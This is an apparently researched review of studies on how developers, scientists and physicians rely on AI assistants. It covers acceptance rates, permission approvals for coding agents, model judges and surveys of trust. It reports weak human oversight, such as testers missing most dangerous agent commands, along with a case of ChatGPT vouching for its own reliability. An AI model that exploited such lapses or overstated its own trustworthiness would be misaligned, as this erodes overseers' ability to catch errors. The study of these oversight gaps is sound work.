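Participants added far more entries with ChatGPT than with the web, whichever they used first. On average, they also added almost twice as many with ChatGPT as from their own knowledge, but the median was slightly lower with ChatGPT. A few people raised the average by pasting ChatGPT's replies into their documents. One participant added 74 entries during the ChatGPT session, a quarter of the roughly 296 that all 30 participants added. Without that person, the average falls to about 7.7 entries.

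#### Longer lists and better lists

The researchers counted every problem or remedy that a participant wrote down, including remedies missing from the lawyer's list, such as two-factor authentication. The totals therefore measure how much people wrote, not how much of it was right. Suppose one developer writes five entries, each about a different one of the ten problems. Another pastes in 40 entries that cover three of the problems and otherwise recommend strong passwords, staff training and regular audits. The second list is eight times as long but covers two fewer problems.

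Length was not a good sign of expertise either. Participants who rated their knowledge of data protection as at least moderate wrote more entries on average than the others (18.7 against 15.2), but their median was lower (11.5 against 13).

Horstmann and colleagues also counted how many participants talked about each problem, how many wrote it down, and how often ChatGPT's replies mentioned it.

| Problem | Participants who discussed it | Chats in which ChatGPT mentioned it | Participants who wrote it down |
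|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | 30 | 30 | 23 |
| Sharing with the hosting company or other third parties | 27 | 25 | 13 |
| Transfer across borders | 19 | 22 | 9 |
| Reuse for ads and recommendations | 21 | 17 (ads), 12 (recommendations) | 1 |
| Reuse for improving the app | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Sharing location data | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Profiling | 4 | 10 | 4 |

Horstmann and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT offered generic good practice and rarely found problems specific to the app unless participants asked about them. The counts for location data and for reuse to improve the app support this, since ChatGPT mentioned each in only six chats. The conclusion fits cross-border transfers less well, because ChatGPT mentioned them in 22 chats, yet only nine participants wrote them down. The gap was even larger for reuse for ads and recommendations, which 21 participants discussed and one wrote down.

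Some of this is probably under-reliance, because participants had a correct warning on the screen and didn't act on it. But a general remark about international transfers is easy to overlook in ten minutes if it doesn't mention Amazon's servers. Some participants may also have thought that a broad entry such as "obtain consent", which 21 of them wrote, already covered the reuse of data.

The study contains most of the data needed to calculate something like RAIR. For each participant, a researcher could count the problems they missed alone but ChatGPT then mentioned, and see how many of those they adopted. The published totals don't link what was missed, mentioned and adopted, so the figure can't be calculated from them. They also don't show how often participants gave up a correct entry because of ChatGPT, since the researchers counted only additions.

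#### Useful but not trusted

ChatGPT's replies depended heavily on what participants typed. Twenty-one people pasted in or summarised the description of the app, while others asked only general or isolated questions. ChatGPT recommended blockchain in only one chat, where the participant had pasted in an academic paper that proposed it as a remedy for privacy risks in fitness apps. Another participant asked whether they could trust the advice. ChatGPT replied that they could, because it reflected industry standards and the rules, but it could have given the same reply after a wrong answer.

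Afterwards, 22 of the 30 participants rated ChatGPT as very or extremely useful, compared with 20 for the web and 10 for their own knowledge. Fourteen said they preferred ChatGPT for privacy research, mostly because it was quick and clear, although participants generally doubted its accuracy. Seven preferred the web, mainly because they trusted it more, and 17 said they would combine sources. A developer can reasonably use a source they distrust to find out what to look into, but pasting its reply into the document without looking further is risky.

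### What students asked for, copied and checked

The finished code from the freelancers' password experiment did not show who had proposed the weak hash functions. In a smaller laboratory study in 2023, Yardim and colleagues had recorded exchanges with LLM assistants as 21 computer science students worked on a similar registration feature under the same four sets of instructions.

Only eight students got the feature working. Two of the ten who had no security instruction hashed the passwords, compared with five of the eleven who had one. Four of those five were also in the group that had to use AI.

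ChatGPT recommended bcrypt to two students in that group, but both ended up with SHA-256, which is too fast for storing passwords. One had trouble adding the bcrypt library to the project, and the other preferred to avoid external libraries. Both then asked for a method that needed none, and ChatGPT gave them SHA-256, in one case without a salt. Someone who saw only the code would think the students had accepted bad advice, because the code doesn't show that they had first turned down good advice as inconvenient.

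Students also followed parts of a reply and ignored the rest. One student, who had no security instruction, asked ChatGPT about validating passwords. The reply mentioned bcrypt among several functional suggestions. The student adopted all of them except bcrypt, and said afterwards that they had not been aware of security. Marking the whole reply as "accepted" would have hidden the student's under-reliance on its most important part.

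The student with the most secure solution read OWASP's guidance, which recommended the password hash function Argon2, consulted Stack Overflow, and only then asked Microsoft Copilot for the code. Another student did nearly as well by copying ChatGPT's bcrypt code, which included a salt, without knowing what a salt was. If the assistants' answers had been wrong, only the student who had read the guidance would have had much chance of noticing.

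Fourteen of the 21 students said they did not trust security suggestions from AI, and eleven stressed the need to check its replies. In the recordings, only two students checked every piece of code before using it. One of these two submitted SHA-256, so even regular checking did not lead that student to choose a good function.

The experiment with freelancers shows a similar gap between what people say and do. Of the 40 freelancers told to store passwords securely, 31 said they would have done so anyway. Of the 40 given no such instruction, only six hashed the passwords in their first submission. Yardim and colleagues assigned the instructions at random, so the two groups should have been similar. Many of the 31 were therefore probably wrong about what they would have done.

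Being watched can also change how people use assistants. The instructions permitted any source on the internet, but some students thought the study might not allow AI. One had ChatGPT open on a personal tablet until the researchers noticed. The recordings may therefore understate how much these students would use an assistant at home.

### A security tool on developers' own code

Developers know things about their own programs that participants in an experiment do not. In *Closing the Gap*, Steenhoek and colleagues (2024) asked 17 Microsoft developers to run a security tool on software they were building or knew well. The tool, a code editor plugin, used a small model to mark lines that might be vulnerable and GPT-4 to filter out likely false alarms and propose repairs.

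On a benchmark of known flaws, 80% of the tool's alerts were correct, but it found only 32% of the flaws. The developers gave direct feedback on 51 alerts and 24 repairs. They considered only about nine of the alerts (18%) and six of the repairs (25%) useful and free of significant problems.

Missing context accounted for about half of the alerts. In one case, the tool warned that an attacker might control the web address a program sends its users to, but the developer knew the address came from an internal database that outsiders could not change. The benchmark used self-contained pieces of Python code, whereas most of the developers worked in TypeScript or C#, on programs where the explanation for a suspicious line could be in another file.

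The 80% benchmark figure compares the tool's alerts with known flaws, while the 18% figure reflects what developers thought of the alerts, so the difference doesn't show that the tool's accuracy fell. These developers were unusually well qualified, since more than half had expertise in building tools that analyse code, but no independent security specialist reviewed the alerts they dismissed. One participant agreed that an alert described a real vulnerability but dismissed it, reasoning that anyone who could reach the file could also reach many other passwords. A specialist might have disagreed. Most of the developers' rejections were calibrated reliance if their judgements were right, but any mistaken rejections were under-reliance, and the study's data don't show how many there were.

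Developers also rejected repairs for reasons unrelated to whether they worked. About a fifth of the repairs did not fit the project, for instance because the tool wrote a new function to clean users' input when the project already had one. Steenhoek and colleagues note that such repairs would pass ordinary tests.

The plugin displayed a confidence score with each alert, and 44% of the comments about this score described using it to rank alerts by importance. But the score expressed the model's confidence that there was a flaw, not how much damage the flaw could do, so a trivial flaw could score higher than a disastrous one.

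Although the developers found few alerts useful, 59% said they would keep using the tool. Its model examined one function at a time. A current model could process far more of a project, so the 18% figure is a poor guide to today's tools. The gap between benchmarks and real projects will probably last longer, because only the developers know some of the relevant facts.

### What happens to agents' pull requests

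Developers now also give whole tasks to *coding agents*, assistants that edit files and run commands by themselves. An agent often submits its work as a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes that a project maintainer can merge or close. Many of these decisions are public on GitHub, so researchers can study large numbers of them without disturbing anyone.

Open-source projects accept agents' work at widely varying rates. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), the average acceptance rate was 83% for OpenAI's agent Codex and 45% for GitHub Copilot, and projects accepted documentation more often than new features and bug fixes. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) covers 1,293 security-related pull requests by agents. Projects merged 68% of those in Python and 57% of those in TypeScript, a difference that the paper suggests may reflect stricter review.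 Merge rates alone can't show whether that is the reason, or whether TypeScript projects gave agents harder work or received worse code.

Projects seem to be somewhat more careful with security than with routine work. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that agents' routine edits often merged quickly, while their security changes met scepticism. Scepticism is useful only if it leads people to reject changes that are wrong, and the records seldom explain why a change was rejected. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes one study which found that most rejections came from abandoned reviews, duplicates, and failed builds or tests. It describes another which found that reviewers had closed most rejected pull requests without commenting on any line of code.

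*Merged, Not Measured* (2026), which examines agents' attempts to fix performance problems, gives the clearest evidence that acceptance is a poor measure of quality. Projects that had previously merged at most 40% of agents' pull requests accepted 33% of these fixes, while those that had merged more than 90% accepted 84%. The projects most favourable to agents accepted 96% of Codex's fixes, and 97% of the merged ones had no third-party review.

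The study also compares 41 Copilot fixes that people merged with 70 that they rejected, all without written comment. The merged fixes came from projects that had accepted 77% of earlier agent pull requests, compared with 45% for the rejected ones. The two groups did not differ in the length of their descriptions, the claims they made or the size of the change, so a project's past acceptance rate predicted the outcome better than these features did.

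There may be good reasons for some of these habits. A project may merge nearly everything because it gives agents only tasks they do well, and the person who requested a fix may have tested it privately before merging it. Someone may also have read code that has no third-party review. But the record looks the same whether the requester tested the fix for an hour or merged it unread.

### Approving an agent's actions

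An agent may also ask for permission while it works, such as to run a command, install a component or read a file. Deciding whether the action is safe is a security judgement, and a mistake may leave no trace in the finished code. For example, a command can delete data or expose a password even though the finished program is correct.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported in August 2026 that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of permission requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Anthropic presents the high rate as a sign that manual review can become habitual, and used it to argue for a mode in which software decides on most requests. It also acknowledges that most requests probably concern safe, routine commands, which people should approve.

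A high approval rate can reflect good or terrible judgement. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous, and a developer approves 970. If the 30 rejections include all 10 dangerous requests, the developer has made 20 mistakes, all of them harmless interruptions, and is right 98% of the time. If the 30 rejected requests are all safe, the developer has made 40 mistakes, including approving all 10 dangerous requests, and is still right 96% of the time. The approval rate is the same in both cases, and accuracy differs by only two percentage points.

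Researchers can tell these developers apart only if they know which requests were dangerous. Anthropic apparently ran such a test. According to a second-hand account on the software blog Hyrax, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the account is accurate, the testers' over-reliance rate was about 86%, and fatigue increased it. The figures come from a company promoting the classifier, and people may behave differently when their own files are at risk.

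Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. Its author infers that developers read plans carefully but click through individual requests. But the agent's plans may be wrong more often than its commands, or users may reject a sound plan because they want something else.

#### Careful reviewers who approve unread

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 users of coding agents how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Sixty-four per cent said they often did so for at least one type. Among individual types, the share was highest for access to the internet and connected tools (36%) and lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%).

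Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Careful code review is therefore weak evidence that a developer also watches what the agent does. Developers who gave agents more independence tended to examine the agents' requests less.

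Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful either. Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more requests.

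These are respondents' own estimates, and some of the actions they approved without a close look may have been familiar and harmless. The survey did not measure how many bad requests people approved. Only 20% of respondents said they logged or audited the agent's actions, so most could not easily have checked them afterwards.

#### What an acceptance log leaves out

Records of merges and approvals have an advantage over laboratory studies because they show what people do in their own work under their own deadlines. But they measure only reliance, since they don't show whether the accepted answer was correct. Like the programming experiments, they also don't include an answer the person gave without the assistant.

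Approvals also don't directly measure trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. It also notes that some agents let users choose between approving once and granting broader permission for a whole session. One click can then cover a hundred actions but appear in a log of clicks as one decision.

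Suppose a company finds that its developers accept 90% of an assistant's answers about licences, up from 70% a year ago. The assistant may have improved, the developers may have learned which questions to ask it, or they may have stopped reading the answers. Only someone who can judge the answers, usually a lawyer for licence questions, can tell which explanation is right.

### Finding someone to judge the answers

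Even developers who have an expert at hand may not ask. In an earlier laboratory study (*Sorry for bugging you so much*, 2025), Horstmann, Hong and colleagues gave 30 professional developers three tasks with privacy requirements in a health app. Ten of the developers could message a certified data protection officer throughout the session, but only four did. One who did not was afraid of asking too much, and the developer who used the chat most apologised for it. The ten with access to the officer produced 7 fully compliant solutions out of 30, compared with 3 for developers who had only a reminder about privacy and 1 for those who had neither the officer nor a reminder.

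Lack of knowledge was only part of the problem. In interviews afterwards, 22 of the 30 developers raised consent as the main condition for sending advertising emails, but none of the 13 working email functions checked for it. Only one participant consulted a language model. Developers can ask an assistant questions without worrying about bothering anyone, which may be part of its appeal, but it would not necessarily have helped those who knew the rule and did not apply it.

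Teams that build specialist assistants face the same shortage of expert time. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, describe a three-person university team building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. One of the researchers worked with the team for 12 weeks in 2025 and observed how it decided when to involve teaching experts.

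The team first wanted to record real consultations, but dropped the idea because recording might have damaged lecturers' trust in the service. It then paid 18 experts to answer questions from a simulated lecturer, which produced more than 130 conversations. That was too few to train the chatbot, so the team had a model generate 1,000 more in the same style. The team did not have time to evaluate these directly before using them for training.

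Experts had more influence on the standards for judging the chatbot. The developers drafted criteria from online advice, found them too generic, and held three workshops in which experts revised them. They planned to have a *model judge*, a language model that scores another model's replies, apply the experts' criteria. They also asked experts to score full conversations, but this proved too tedious. The developers then scored the conversations themselves, reasoning that the workshops had taught them how an expert would decide, and used the model judge alongside their own ratings.

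Each of these decisions made sense for a small team, but together they moved the final judgement from experts to people and software imitating experts. The team adjusted the judge's instructions until its rankings came closer to the manual ratings, but the technical lead said that small changes to the instructions could change the scores. In the workshops, the experts had also disagreed with some of the judge's ratings and could not test whether their new wording fixed the problem. This is one team working on teaching advice, so it can show how such shortcuts come about but not how common they are.

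#### Why a model judge does not fill the gap

A company could have a model judge label every answer in its acceptance log as right or wrong, but the resulting "accuracy" would measure how far the developers agree with the judge. If the assistant and the judge have both learned the same outdated rule about data transfers, the judge will mark the wrong answer as right, and the developer who accepted it will appear well calibrated. A model judge can also differ greatly from experts. In the Polish exam experiment, GPT-4o gave high marks to judgments that the official committee had failed.

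Errors by the judge also distort the overall rate. Let *e* be the true share of wrong answers, *s* the share of wrong answers that the judge catches, and *f* the share of right answers that it wrongly rejects. The share of answers that the judge marks as wrong is then

*es* + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose developers accepted 1,000 answers, of which 100 were wrong. A judge that catches 60% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones will mark 60 + 45 = 105 as wrong. That total is almost correct, but 45 of the 105 answers were right, and the judge missed 40 wrong ones. If the judge tends to miss the same errors as the assistant and catches only 20% of wrong answers, it will mark 20 + 45 = 65 as wrong. The company would then underestimate the number of wrong answers its developers accepted by about a third.

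With known values of *s* and *f*, the company could correct the estimate:

*e* = (share marked wrong − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the example with the weaker judge, this gives (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.20 − 0.05) = 0.10, the true rate. The correction recovers the overall rate but doesn't identify which answers were wrong. To estimate *s* and *f*, the company needs experts to label a separate sample of answers for each kind of question, because a judge that reliably spots an unsafe database query may still miss an outdated rule on data transfers.

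## What developers say they trust and check

Asking developers how far they trust an assistant and how they check its answers is much cheaper than having experts label those answers. Surveys also reach people who would not attend a laboratory session. But developers' replies depend heavily on the wording of the question, what they remember and what they are willing to admit.

### Trust on condition

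Stack Overflow's annual survey of programmers, *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), received 30,903 responses. Of these respondents, 14,304 answered a question about how much they trusted "the output from AI tools or AI agents as part of your workflow", choosing one of six replies.

| Reply | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
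| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Nearly half chose ease of verification as a condition for trusting an assistant's answer, and specialist judgements are usually hard to verify. By that standard, these developers would trust an assistant's sorting function but not its opinion on moving location data to an American server. However, respondents decide for themselves what counts as easy to verify. A developer who confirms that a cited GDPR article exists may feel that they have verified the whole answer.

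Stack Overflow adds up the four replies that express some trust in 2026, gets 87%, and calls this a huge increase from 31% in 2025. The comparison doesn't work because the question changed. In 2025, respondents rated their trust in "the accuracy of the output from AI tools" on a scale from high trust to high distrust. According to Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 33% trusted it, not 31%, and 46% distrusted it. Someone who somewhat distrusted AI's accuracy in 2025 could have chosen "when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without changing their mind. If we count only people who trust AI "for many tasks", the 2026 figure is 23%, and trust seems to have fallen.

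The figures on use have a similar break in 2026, when the survey question changed. The share of respondents using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that the 2026 question asked about respondents' "role at work" instead of their "development process", and that respondents ticked the kinds of tool they used. In the new survey, 73% of people who use coding assistants or agents use them daily, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). The overview's claim that 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day seems to refer only to daily users.

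Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that daily use of agents at work rose from 14% in the 2025 survey to 37% in a shorter April 2026 survey that asked the same question. Different people may have answered the second survey, but the rise is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

Developers also sometimes use AI tools they don't trust. In 2025, 79% of respondents used AI tools and 33% trusted their accuracy. If roughly the same people answered both questions, at least 46% used AI without reporting that they trusted it. In the fitness app sessions, which involved fewer people, many participants also preferred ChatGPT for privacy research although they generally doubted its accuracy.

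Most respondents (93%) also said it is at least somewhat important for AI to cite its sources. This rating doesn't show whether developers open the citations, although Stack Overflow presents them as the way developers verify AI's answers. Only 16% reported visiting Stack Overflow more often to check where an AI answer came from, though developers can also check sources elsewhere. Stack Overflow sells its archive of answers as data for AI, so it has a commercial interest in good sources being seen as important.

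None of these percentages represents developers in general, because Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and mailing list, and people choose whether to take part. Fewer than half of the 2026 respondents answered the trust question.

### What researchers who code do to check

In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 written accounts by scientists who program. They collected the accounts in July and August 2025, almost all from the United States. Each respondent described one recent task for which they had used AI, how they used it and how they decided the result was acceptable. ChatGPT was the main tool for 62% of respondents.

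Unlike a developer with a legal question, these scientists usually know the field that sets the standard, such as biology or economics, and may know less about the code. They still often can't tell whether a result is right by looking at it, because they write programs to find out things they don't yet know.

O'Brien and colleagues could classify 506 of the accounts. Many people described more than one check.

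| Check described | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the code | 267 | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 114 | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 98 | 19.4% |
| Looked at a chart or other image | 82 | 16.2% |
| Used their own knowledge or intuition | 56 | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or published work | 45 | 8.9% |
| Compared the result with a known one | 38 | 7.5% |
| Ran automated tests | 14 | 2.8% |
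| Asked the AI to explain | 14 | 2.8% |
| Asked another person to review it | 10 | 2.0% |
| Checked the mathematics by hand | 6 | 1.2% |
| Asked a second AI | 2 | 0.4% |

The researchers counted only what people wrote, so the figures are minimums. Somebody who looked at a chart must have run the code that drew it, but the researchers counted this as running the code only if the person mentioned doing so. They also counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the person clearly meant a set of automated tests. About 29% of the respondents said elsewhere in the survey that they regularly wrote tests for individual parts of their programs, so the 2.8% is not the share of scientists who ever use automated tests. Perhaps these respondents seldom tested code from an assistant, or didn't think the tests worth mentioning.

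Running the code can be a good check or almost no check, depending on the task. Suppose a scientist asks for code to combine a table of patients with a table of blood tests, and the code drops every patient whose identification number has a typing error. It runs without an error message and produces a tidy table, so the scientist may not notice that patients are missing. But a scientist who asks for thicker lines on a chart can see at once whether the lines are thicker. One respondent called such results "literally visually validated", and O'Brien and colleagues accept that checking them this way may be entirely reasonable.

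People adapted their checks to the task to some extent. Of the 88 accounts of fixing errors, 31 mentioned only running the code, compared with 7 of the 59 for mathematical and scientific computing, where most people combined several checks. One respondent created two small files for which the right answer was obvious and ran them through the code. Another tried the code on a small dataset with a known result. A third said they read less of the code as it became more complicated, which is when faults are hardest to notice by running it.

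O'Brien and colleagues distinguish checks that stay within the exchange between the person and the AI, such as asking the same model to explain its code, from those that bring in independent evidence. Independent evidence includes documentation, a known result, a calculation by hand and another person's opinion. At most 99 of the 506 accounts, or about 20%, mentioned any of these four. Running the program would not help to check an answer about privacy law, so only independent evidence would be useful there.

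### Confidence in one's own checking

The respondents also rated, on separate scales from 1 to 5, their confidence that they could do the task alone, that the AI could do it, and that they could evaluate the AI's output.

Less experienced programmers trusted the AI more than themselves, while those with more than about four years of experience trusted themselves more. The difference came from self-confidence, which rose with experience (a correlation of 0.28). Confidence in the AI was the same at every level of experience. The survey asked only about occasions when people had used an AI, so that confidence may have looked different if they had also described tasks they would never give to one.

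A beginner who trusts the AI more than themselves is not necessarily over-relying on it. If they would get half of their tasks right alone and the AI would get 80% right, they are right to trust it more. The danger is that they may have little chance of noticing the 20% it gets wrong.

The most important result for measurement is that the third rating, confidence in evaluating the output, had no detectable relationship with the checks people described. Those who mentioned reading the code averaged 4.27 and the others 4.09, a difference that was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. People who described more checks were not noticeably more confident either (a correlation of 0.05).

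People's confidence in their evaluations was more closely related to how much they trusted the AI (0.33) and how well they thought they could do the task alone (0.30). These two ratings were unrelated to each other, so the pattern is not just due to some people rating everything highly. Together, the two ratings account for about a fifth of the variation in confidence.

A company might ask its developers how confident they are that they have properly checked an assistant's answers about licences. On this evidence, their ratings would be a poor guide to what they had done, and would partly reflect how much they liked the assistant. This is a serious problem for using such ratings to detect over-reliance, because a developer who trusts the assistant completely may glance at an answer and confidently report having checked it.

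Respondents' confidence may still be informative. They were more confident about evaluating charts, where mistakes are often visible, than about fixing errors, so they seem to have had some sense of which results were easy to judge. An expert may also be right to feel confident after a short look. To find out whether people's confidence is justified, researchers would have to compare it with their accuracy, as they do for models. O'Brien and colleagues had no record of which outputs were correct, and say that their data cannot establish the quality of anyone's evaluation.

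The lack of a relationship between checking and confidence is also less certain for the strongest checks, tests and outside review. So few people mentioned these that the researchers compared confidence separately only for the five most common kinds of check. The short written accounts may also leave out detail. Someone who wrote "I ran it" may have compared every number with an earlier result, which would make any real relationship harder to detect.

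### Whether security specialists check more

People who handle vulnerabilities professionally describe much more thorough checking. *Software Vulnerability Management in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Kholoosi, Le and Babar, 2025) surveyed 60 practitioners between March and May 2025 whose work involves finding security flaws, judging their severity, and fixing and reporting them. About 70% had security-focused jobs, such as testing systems by attacking them, and 51 of the 60 had used AI for this work.

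Of those 51, 80% said that AI mainly gave them recommendations that a person had to review. Another 14% said it supplemented their existing methods without directly affecting decisions, and 6%, or about three people, let it automate decisions with little oversight.

Kholoosi and colleagues also asked how people verified answers from language models. Participants mentioned expert review 29 times, comparison with security standards and other authoritative sources 18 times, comparison with other tools or models 17 times, and reproducing the flaw in an isolated system 17 times. These figures count statements, and one person could make several. One participant was less methodical, relying on "my feelings" and giving limited trust to answers that made sense.

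Specialists have good reasons to check AI answers differently from the way other developers do. They know the standards and already have tools that look for the same flaws. The participants used conventional security testing tools and manual review more often than AI, so they often had something to compare its answers with. False alarms can also waste a lot of their time. One participant spent five hours testing a flaw that an AI tool had reported before concluding that it was not a problem.

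Some of their checks have weaknesses. One participant treated a reported flaw as a false alarm if the team could not reproduce the attack. But a team may fail to reproduce a real attack because its test system has different settings or because nobody thought of the right input. Rejecting a correct warning for this reason would be under-reliance, even though the team checked carefully.

#### Different habits or different questions

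The contrast with the scientists is hard to interpret because the two surveys used different questions. O'Brien and colleagues asked how a person had judged one particular result. Kholoosi and colleagues asked what measures people take, which prompts them to list everything they do when they are being careful and assumes that they do something. A specialist who looks up a standard for one answer in ten and skims the other nine would truthfully mention standards to Kholoosi and colleagues, but would have a 90% chance of describing skimming to O'Brien and colleagues.

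The specialists also had more reason to appear careful. Kholoosi and colleagues recruited them on a freelancing website, questioned them individually about their experience, paid them 50 Australian dollars and told them that the researchers would assess the quality of their answers. The team rejected 7 of the 67 completed surveys. They suspected that an AI had written three of these, which contained long, flawless paragraphs but were submitted in about 15 minutes, less than half the usual time. The other four had generic or repetitive answers.

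Earlier interviews suggest that part of the difference is real and comes from what people check for. Klemmer and colleagues interviewed 27 professionals in 2024 about using AI assistants in secure software development, and also analysed Reddit posts. According to Kholoosi and colleagues' summary, developers commonly inspected and tested AI-generated code in several steps, but mostly to see whether it worked, with little explicit attention to security. A developer and a specialist might therefore both truthfully report "several checks" when only the specialist's would reveal an SQL injection. The interviews describe assistants and habits from before coding agents became common.

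Kholoosi and colleagues conclude that organisational safeguards, such as mandatory review by a colleague, effectively calibrate trust in AI for this work. But a second reviewer helps only if they look for something the first one missed. Their survey can't support the conclusion because it has no data on how many wrong answers got through.

Observation would be a better test of whether specialists behave differently. In Yardim and colleagues' laboratory study, far more students stressed the need to check AI's replies than consistently checked them. Specialists may not exaggerate as much. Researchers could find out by asking both groups, in the same words, about their most recent AI answer and comparing what they say with a record of the session.

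### What developers say about licensing

Developers can't test the answer to a licence question the way a security specialist can try to reproduce an attack, and most have had little preparation for such questions. Wintersgill, Stalnaker and colleagues (2025), in *Developers’ Perspectives on Software Licensing*, surveyed 58 developers between February and June 2025 and interviewed seven of them. Twenty-three (40%) had no training in licensing, and another 25 had only informal training, such as teaching themselves or learning from an employer.

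The developers' most frequent licensing tasks were identifying the licences of the components they used, understanding the terms of their development tools and checking that their software complied with every relevant licence. But for every task listed, more people answered "never" or "occasionally" than "frequently" or "all the time". Forty-two of the 58 developers had never spent time changing their software's licence, and 40 had never dealt with a licence exception.

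Legal answers rarely produce feedback in any case, and this infrequency makes it even harder to learn when an assistant is reliable.

Developers in some organisations can consult a legal team or an open source programme office, which manages the company's use of open-source software. Wintersgill and colleagues warn that leaving compliance entirely to these experts may delay it until near the end of development, when a problem can waste a lot of work. An assistant is attractive partly because developers can get an answer from it before building on a component.

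Software can help with part of licence compliance. Wintersgill and colleagues mention Fossology, an open-source compliance tool, and Black Duck, a commercial one, as well as software bills of materials, which are inventories of the components in a program. A developer can check an assistant's answer against an inventory. If the assistant assumes that a library has a permissive licence and the inventory lists the GPL, the developer knows that the advice is based on a false assumption. The developer cannot tell from the inventory whether the company's use of a GPL library is lawful.

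Generative AI could help with that second, interpretive step. Wintersgill and colleagues cite several studies that have tried it for compliance, and they look for opportunities to use it in future licensing tools. But some of the questions have no agreed answer. Version 2 of the GPL applies to any work "based on the Program", but the licence does not make clear whether a program that calls a library counts as one, or whether this depends on how the two are linked. Open source lawyers told the researchers in an earlier study that this was unresolved, so an assistant that answers only "yes" or "no" would overstate what is known.

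The sample is small and not representative. The researchers recruited thirty-eight respondents through their professional networks. Another seventeen responded to invitations in online programming communities with a combined membership of more than 485,000, so those who replied were probably unusually interested in licences or unusually willing to fill in surveys.

### Trust without an answer key

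A survey of trust can put two developers in the same category even when they need different advice. Suppose both say that they trust AI for many tasks, including important work decisions. One asks only about single licences, on which their assistant is right 95 times in 100. The other asks about combinations of licences, on which it is right 60 times in 100. If both accept every answer, the first accepts 5 wrong answers in every 100 and the second accepts 40.

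Distrust is ambiguous in the same way. A developer who says they don't trust AI on legal questions may have found several mistakes in its answers, and that evidence may still apply. Or they may have tried one weak model in 2023 and none since, in which case they may now be rejecting mostly correct advice.

A rise in trust is as hard to interpret as a rise in acceptance, because it may not match an improvement in the models. To check, researchers would need to know how accurate the models were on the tasks respondents had in mind, and they can't identify those tasks from a general question about "output".

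A survey can check respondents' answers against an expert's. Almeida and colleagues did this with licensing cases and found that developers matched a lawyer in 62% of them. Researchers could add an assistant's reply, sometimes correct and sometimes wrong, to each case and ask respondents whether they would act on it and how confident they were. The survey would still record only intentions, but it could show whether people who say they trust AI only when they can verify it are better at rejecting its wrong answers.

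## Experiments on accepting wrong answers outside programming

Studies of other kinds of work more often record each person's answer before showing the model's. Researchers can then tell whether the model's answer corrected a mistake or led someone to abandon a right answer. Few developer studies do this. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports the switch rate, RAIR and RSR of people who made 50 predictions with advice from several AIs. Similar experiments cover medicine, law and science puzzles.

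### Doctors who answered twice

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recruited 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw the answer of an assistant called CORA and the passages it had retrieved from clinical guidelines and a textbook. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. The researchers never told the physicians whether an answer was right.

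Over 736 pairs of answers, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. The published counts can be combined into a fuller breakdown:

| Unaided answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

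The physicians adopted 110 of the 171 right answers they had missed, a RAIR of 64.3%. They kept 31 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted, an RSR of 64.6%. Their changes helped in 110 cases and did harm in 23, a ratio of nearly five to one. Seventeen of the harmful changes followed a wrong answer from CORA. The other six are odd, because CORA had agreed with the physician's right answer. They may have been slips, or something in the passages may have made the physicians doubt their answers.

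The average rose even though physicians gave up about a third of the right answers that CORA contradicted. CORA could have helped them in 171 cases and harmed them in only 48. If these numbers had been reversed, the same RAIR and RSR would have produced about 31 helpful changes and 61 harmful ones, and accuracy would have fallen by about four points. The ratio of five to one therefore reflects how good CORA was as well as how well the physicians judged it.

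CORA alone was right on 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting every answer. They caught 31 of its errors but rejected 61 of its right answers. With perfect judgement they would have reached 94%. Accuracy counts these mistakes equally, although a doctor might reasonably consider it worse to abandon a correct diagnosis than to fail to correct a wrong one.

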